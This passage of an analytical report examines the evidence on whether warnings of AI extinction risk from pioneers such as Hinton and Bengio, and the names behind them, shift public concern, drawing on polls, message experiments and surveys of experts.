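The only estimate of fading in these studies comes from Otto, who cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects tend to persist "over time". That could mean that half the effect fades and the rest stays, in which case the first round's rise of 6.8 points in the mean probability of extinction would become a lasting 3.4. It could also mean that the effect halves every month, in which case it would fall to 0.85 points after three months and practically vanish after a year. Only the first pattern would show up in yearly polls.

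Even under the more generous assumption, national polls would struggle to detect the result. Suppose one American in five heard a warning, each raised their estimate by 6.8 points on average, and half of that lasted. The national mean would rise by

$$0.20\times6.8\times0.5\approx0.7$$

points. Answers to questions like this vary enormously, with a standard deviation of perhaps 28 points. Two polls of 1,000 people would then have a margin of error of about 2.5 points on the difference between them, and a pollster would need around 13,000 people in each poll to bring the margin down to 0.7. A warning could therefore work in the way the experiments suggest and leave no visible trace in most of the polls taken since 2023.

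Outside the laboratory, people may hear a warning many times. Hinton repeated his for more than three years, and each repetition could restore some of the effect that had faded. People also hear replies from LeCun and others, while a participant who reads five headlines on one side hears none. An experiment with a single exposure can't show whether the repetition or the replies matter more.

Hoes and Gilardi could fairly easily have run a follow-up. They kept the people from their February experiment out of the later ones, so they had a way to recognise them. If they had invited those 3,000 people back in June and asked them the capability question again, without any headlines, they could have measured how much of the 0.28 was left after four months.

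## Experiments that vary who gives the warning

When Hinton says that AI might wipe out humanity, people may respond to the argument or to the fact that Hinton is making it. The second response is the endorsement effect. Many less famous people gave the same warning in 2023, and if the pioneers' names added nothing, any of them could have had the same influence with the same publicity.

### Isolating the name

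To measure the endorsement effect, a researcher shows the same warning to two randomly assigned groups, with Hinton's name for one and without it for the other. A third group sees no warning. The table gives invented averages for each group's estimate of the chance of extinction.

| Group | Average stated chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| No warning | 15% |
| Warning without a name | 18% |
| The same warning with Hinton's name | 20% |

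The text adds 3 points and the name adds another 2. A researcher who showed one group an interview with Hinton and the other group nothing would find a 5-point effect, but couldn't tell how much came from what he said and how much from his name. The interview would also add the interviewer's introduction, the broadcaster's reputation and Hinton's calm manner. Comparing it with an interview with an unknown scientist wouldn't isolate the effect of the name unless both scientists said the same things equally well.

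Even the better design can go wrong. Participants who have followed the news may recognise the argument and think of Hinton without seeing his name, which makes the effect of naming him look smaller. Participants who have never heard of him need more than his name, so the researcher has to add a description such as "a Nobel Prize winner who left Google to speak freely". That description gives two reasons to trust him, his expertise and his sacrifice, and separating their effects would require further versions that each mention only one.

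### YouGov's test of April 2023

YouGov came close to this design in its redesigned poll of 7 to 11 April 2023. It asked 1,000 Americans whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and randomly gave each person one of three wordings. The shortest named no backers. The second repeated the 3 April wording, which cited the fears of the more than 1,000 technology leaders behind the pause letter. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that would have large benefits.

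| Wording | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backers | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Technology leaders and their fears | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Technology leaders, their fears and critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |

With about 333 people per wording, the margin of error on the difference between the first two is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.57\times0.43+0.61\times0.39}{333}}\approx0.075$$

or 7.5 points, and nearly 10 after the allowance for weighting used earlier for YouGov's trend. The 4-point difference could therefore reflect anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 14. YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect. It may be right, but a test this small could easily have missed an effect of 8 points. Cutting the margin to 4 points would have taken about 1,900 people per wording.

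A comparison between polls suggests that other things mattered at least as much as the backers. In YouGov's poll of 3 April, the second wording drew 69 percent support, 8 points more than the same words a week later, a gap larger than its margin of error of about 7 points. The earlier poll came closer to the publication of the pause letter, and its respondents had just been asked about AI overtaking human intelligence. In the later poll, people had first answered questions about nine ways humanity might end, so even those who saw no backers had already been thinking about extinction.

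The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the endorsement. The same people read about both the technology leaders and their fears, so either could have caused a rise in support. And the test measured support for a policy, not concern about AI. A person can favour a six-month pause because of cheating in schools, or believe that AI will kill everyone and think six months is useless. YouGov ran the test weeks before Hinton left Google, and none of the wordings named him or Bengio.

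### Experiments that change the source

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same extinction warning, attributed to Hinton or Bengio for some and to somebody else or nobody for others. The closest experiments use unnamed experts, concern other claims about AI or lack random assignment.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied both the message and its source. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans from Prolific to read one of four short texts or no text. Two texts said that AI could save energy in buildings, and two said that it could use as much electricity as a whole country. The texts in each pair were almost identical, but one credited the claim to a scientist and the other to a news article. People then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The table shows the change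 compared with people who read nothing.

| Message | From a scientist | From a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses too much energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the warning shifted people's views by 20 to 30 points, while its source shifted them by 2 at most. The source had a detectable effect on only one of the many outcomes, how much people preferred an AI-enabled fridge to an ordinary one, and with so many tests that effect could easily be chance. The content had wider effects. People who read about electricity use also became 10.5 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity, although the text didn't mention extinction.

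The contrast between the sources was weak, because a news article about a scientific claim carries some of the scientist's authority. The experiment also had no version without a source. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment that did. Its 1,601 participants read a message in favour of a policy, with a label crediting it to an expert AI or a human expert, or with no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. The researchers had chosen policies on which few people had strong views, to give the labels the best chance of mattering, and had planned the sample to detect a 3-point gap between the two labels.

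Crediting a message to "a scientist" or "an expert" seems to add little when the message already contains an argument. A famous name could do more, since people see the label "a scientist" every day.

The data for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) come from an experiment with a wider range of sources. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on the social network Weibo about a risk from AI. The post was attributed to scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI, and described either a visible or an invisible risk. Participants rated their fear of AI and the credibility of the post, which makes this experiment more relevant to pioneers' warnings than the two above. But with about 106 people per source, it could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about 0.4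 standard deviations or more. Zhang has published the data and design but no summary of the results.

Warnings from company heads have been tested less formally. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which American liberals and conservatives used a dial to record their reactions while they listened to a script. In late July 2026, the script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the firm replaced this appeal with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants hadn't heard of. The new script was much more persuasive, and many participants were horrified.

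This might mean that an incident persuades conservatives better than an authority does. But Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script, ran the two rounds with different groups on different dates, did not assign participants at random, and reports no figures. Musk, Altman and Amodei also sell the technology they warn about, so conservatives' reaction to them is weak evidence of how conservatives would react to a retired scientist.

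### When an expert's number is lower than the listener's

An appeal to expert opinion may have backfired in polls by AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls with about 570 people in total. Each person estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something close to it, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. In the main poll of 500, 20 percent raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 points, and the argument from expert opinion did worst of the eleven.

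With about 45 people per argument, last place could be due to chance. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and the result for its control argument supports that description. Some people read that AI might contribute a lot to music production, presented as an argument that AI threatens humanity, and rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

There is a good explanation for the experts' poor showing, however. The argument told people that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but participants had started with an average of 24 percent and a median of 11. A comment on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that most people who believed the experts would have to lower their estimates. If a person gives the expert's figure a weight *w* and keeps the rest of their own opinion, the new estimate is

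$$(1-w)\times\text{own estimate}+w\times\text{expert's estimate}$$

If people give an expert's figure a weight of 0.2, someone whose own estimate is 24 percent will lower it to about 20 after hearing "5 percent." Hearing 15 percent, the middle of Hinton's range, would lower that estimate to about 22 but raise an estimate of 11 percent to nearly 12. The expert's figure will often be lower than the listener's. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) also found that the public considers the destruction of humanity by AI more likely than academic AI experts do.

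The same commenter proposed a follow-up experiment that would attribute the argument to Hinton, Bengio or Musk, with LeCun for comparison. A careful version would also vary whether people see a probability estimate, because "Hinton is worried" and "Hinton says 10 to 20 percent" could move the same person's concern in opposite directions.

### Why a pioneer's name might matter

Expertise is the most obvious reason a pioneer's warning might persuade people. Its effect depends on how much listeners trust people in the field, and *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general. If that distrust is directed at people building AI for companies, it might not extend to Hinton, and might even help him by making his criticism of those companies more welcome.

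Authority also seems to persuade less well than explanation. Kim (2025), in *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, ran an experiment with 1,435 people using articles about the effects of climate change in Miami. Some read an article that explained how scientists had reached their conclusions, and others read one that relied mainly on the experts' standing. The explanation made people more willing to accept the message, mainly because they felt less pressured, but it didn't increase support for policy. The CAIS statement, with one sentence and a long list of names, relies almost entirely on authority. Hinton's interviews contain more explanation, which is another reason not to attribute their influence to his name alone.

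The second mechanism is speaking against one's own interest. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes evidence that listeners care about a speaker's motives. People in those studies were more open to political positions they disagreed with when they thought the argument came from an AI, partly because they assumed an AI wasn't trying to persuade them. This openness doesn't necessarily mean they accepted the argument.

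Whether Hinton benefits depends on what listeners think his interests are, and some critics see extinction warnings as good for business. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who sowed doubt about the harm from smoking. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. People who believe this will hear Altman's warning as an advertisement, and may hear Hinton's the same way if they see his name above Altman's on the CAIS statement. A simple experiment could test this by showing people the statement with only the scientists' names, only the executives' names, both or neither. A poll finding that most Americans agree with the statement can't test this, because it doesn't compare responses to different signatories.

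### Consensus, and what climate messages suggest

The third mechanism is perceived consensus. The impression that experts in general agree with Hinton may move people more than Hinton himself does. In communication researchers' gateway belief model, a message first changes what people think experts believe, then what they believe themselves, and finally what they support. The effect usually shrinks at each step.

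The best measurements come from research on climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people, some of whom read that scientists agree human-caused climate change is real. It gives effects as *d*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The last column shows how much an effect of that size would change a share that started at 50 percent.

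| Outcome | *d* | Approximate change in a 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| Misperceptions of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 18 points |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 2 to 4 points |
| Worry | 0.05 | 2 points |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | – |

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, the range of uncertainty for the message's effect on worry includes zero. A second version, which added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, worked no better. A pooled analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food found a similar pattern, with an effect of 0.55 on perceived consensus and 0.12 on belief. People evidently change their view of what scientists think much more than they change their own beliefs.

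An AI warning that worked equally well would add perhaps 2 percentage points to the share of its readers who say they are worried. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, but YouGov's pause test had 333.

The climate results might understate the effect of the AI warnings. Both messages worked better on people who hadn't heard them before. Most adults have been hearing about climate change for decades, but few people in 2023 had heard that AI scientists feared extinction. Politics may also have interfered less with the AI warnings. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that Americans' views of AI were less polarised than their views of climate science, and quotes the researcher Dror Walter, who thought AI had not been politicised, "at least not yet". The party split in the 2026 polls suggests that this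 advantage is disappearing.

The strongest reason to expect a smaller effect is that the consensus doesn't exist. A reply in *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* answers "There isn't" and adds that it is unclear who the experts would be. The more than 350 signatures on the CAIS statement don't establish a consensus, because they don't show how many researchers would have refused to sign.

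*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people that scientists agreed about beneficial AI indirectly increased support for AI research. The message affected people's impression of the consensus, which made them more hopeful and gave them more favourable beliefs about AI. A message that scientists agreed about AI's dangers could presumably increase fear in the same way, if such agreement existed.

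Very high agreement among scientists can also make people suspicious. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), based on a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, starts from the idea that people learn about the scientists, as well as the climate, from a consensus message. If nearly all the scientists agree, they may be very good at their work or very biased. Visible dissent might therefore make AI scientists look more honest as a group, even as it makes each of them less persuasive.

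### When experts disagree in public

Anybody who read past the first headline soon came across LeCun's dissent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) illustrates how far apart experts are by contrasting LeCun, who puts the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) describes LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as the strongest voices at any major AI company against the idea of extinction. It also records a disagreement within Google. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, signed the CAIS statement, while Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told a summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out.

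The few experiments on conflicting messages have had mixed results. In YouGov's pause test, adding critics lowered support by one point, far less than the margin of error. The first AI Impacts poll listed counterarguments under every argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk of extinction, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. A split that lopsided would happen by chance only about once in 80 tries. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose slightly overall. These were separate polls, so something else may have differed between them, but the reversal suggests that hearing a warning together with its rebuttal can leave people less worried than before.

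Research on emergency warnings suggests the opposite. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 people in China. When a government warning and an AI warning disagreed about how severe a disaster would be, people tended to follow the more severe one, partly because they imagined regretting it if they hadn't. Someone who hears both Hinton and LeCun might reason the same way and decide to be on the safe side. But people can easily shelter from a storm and can't shelter from extinction, so anticipated regret is likely to have less influence on beliefs about extinction. It may have more influence on policy views, since survey participants can support a pause without giving anything up.

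*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, which gives a broader view of the field than Hinton and LeCun alone. Only 3 percent gave an answer about existential risk when asked in June and July 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. The researchers at University College London (UCL) who ran the survey call the 3 percent figure a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative dangers.

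The question measured researchers' priorities, not whether they believe AI could cause extinction. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance can still name disinformation if they think it is certain. The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers, as the shares for some categories show.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
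| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligent systems | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment of humans | 1.0% |

The last four categories are closely related, and together they come to at most 10.4 percent, since one answer could count in up to three categories. That would put them level with malicious use, the top answer. Karanam acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. But if these categories are grouped, those about misuse and overuse should be too. She finds that nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some form of misuse or overuse, so the team's main conclusion still holds.

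The UCL team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed answers from about 4 percent of them. The response rate it reports, 7.6 percent, counts everyone who started the survey. The team collected the answers two years before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The rival survey, in which AI researchers gave a median 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, also has critics. O'Donovan and colleagues object that it came from an organisation concerned with existential risk and treated researchers as forecasters. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried, which the pioneers'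 supporters can cite in reply to such headcounts. Learning about AI safety might make people more worried, or worried people might be more likely to read about it.

A survey that chose its experts more deliberately didn't find agreement either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 percent picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5 percent of them.

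A journalist could accurately write that half of the AI researchers in one survey saw at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, or that only 3 percent of those in another called extinction their main worry. The first sentence would probably alarm people who had never thought about the subject, and the second would probably reassure them. Researchers could randomly assign a few thousand people to read one sentence or the other, with or without Hinton's name attached, to measure how much the public's reaction depends on which experts it hears about.
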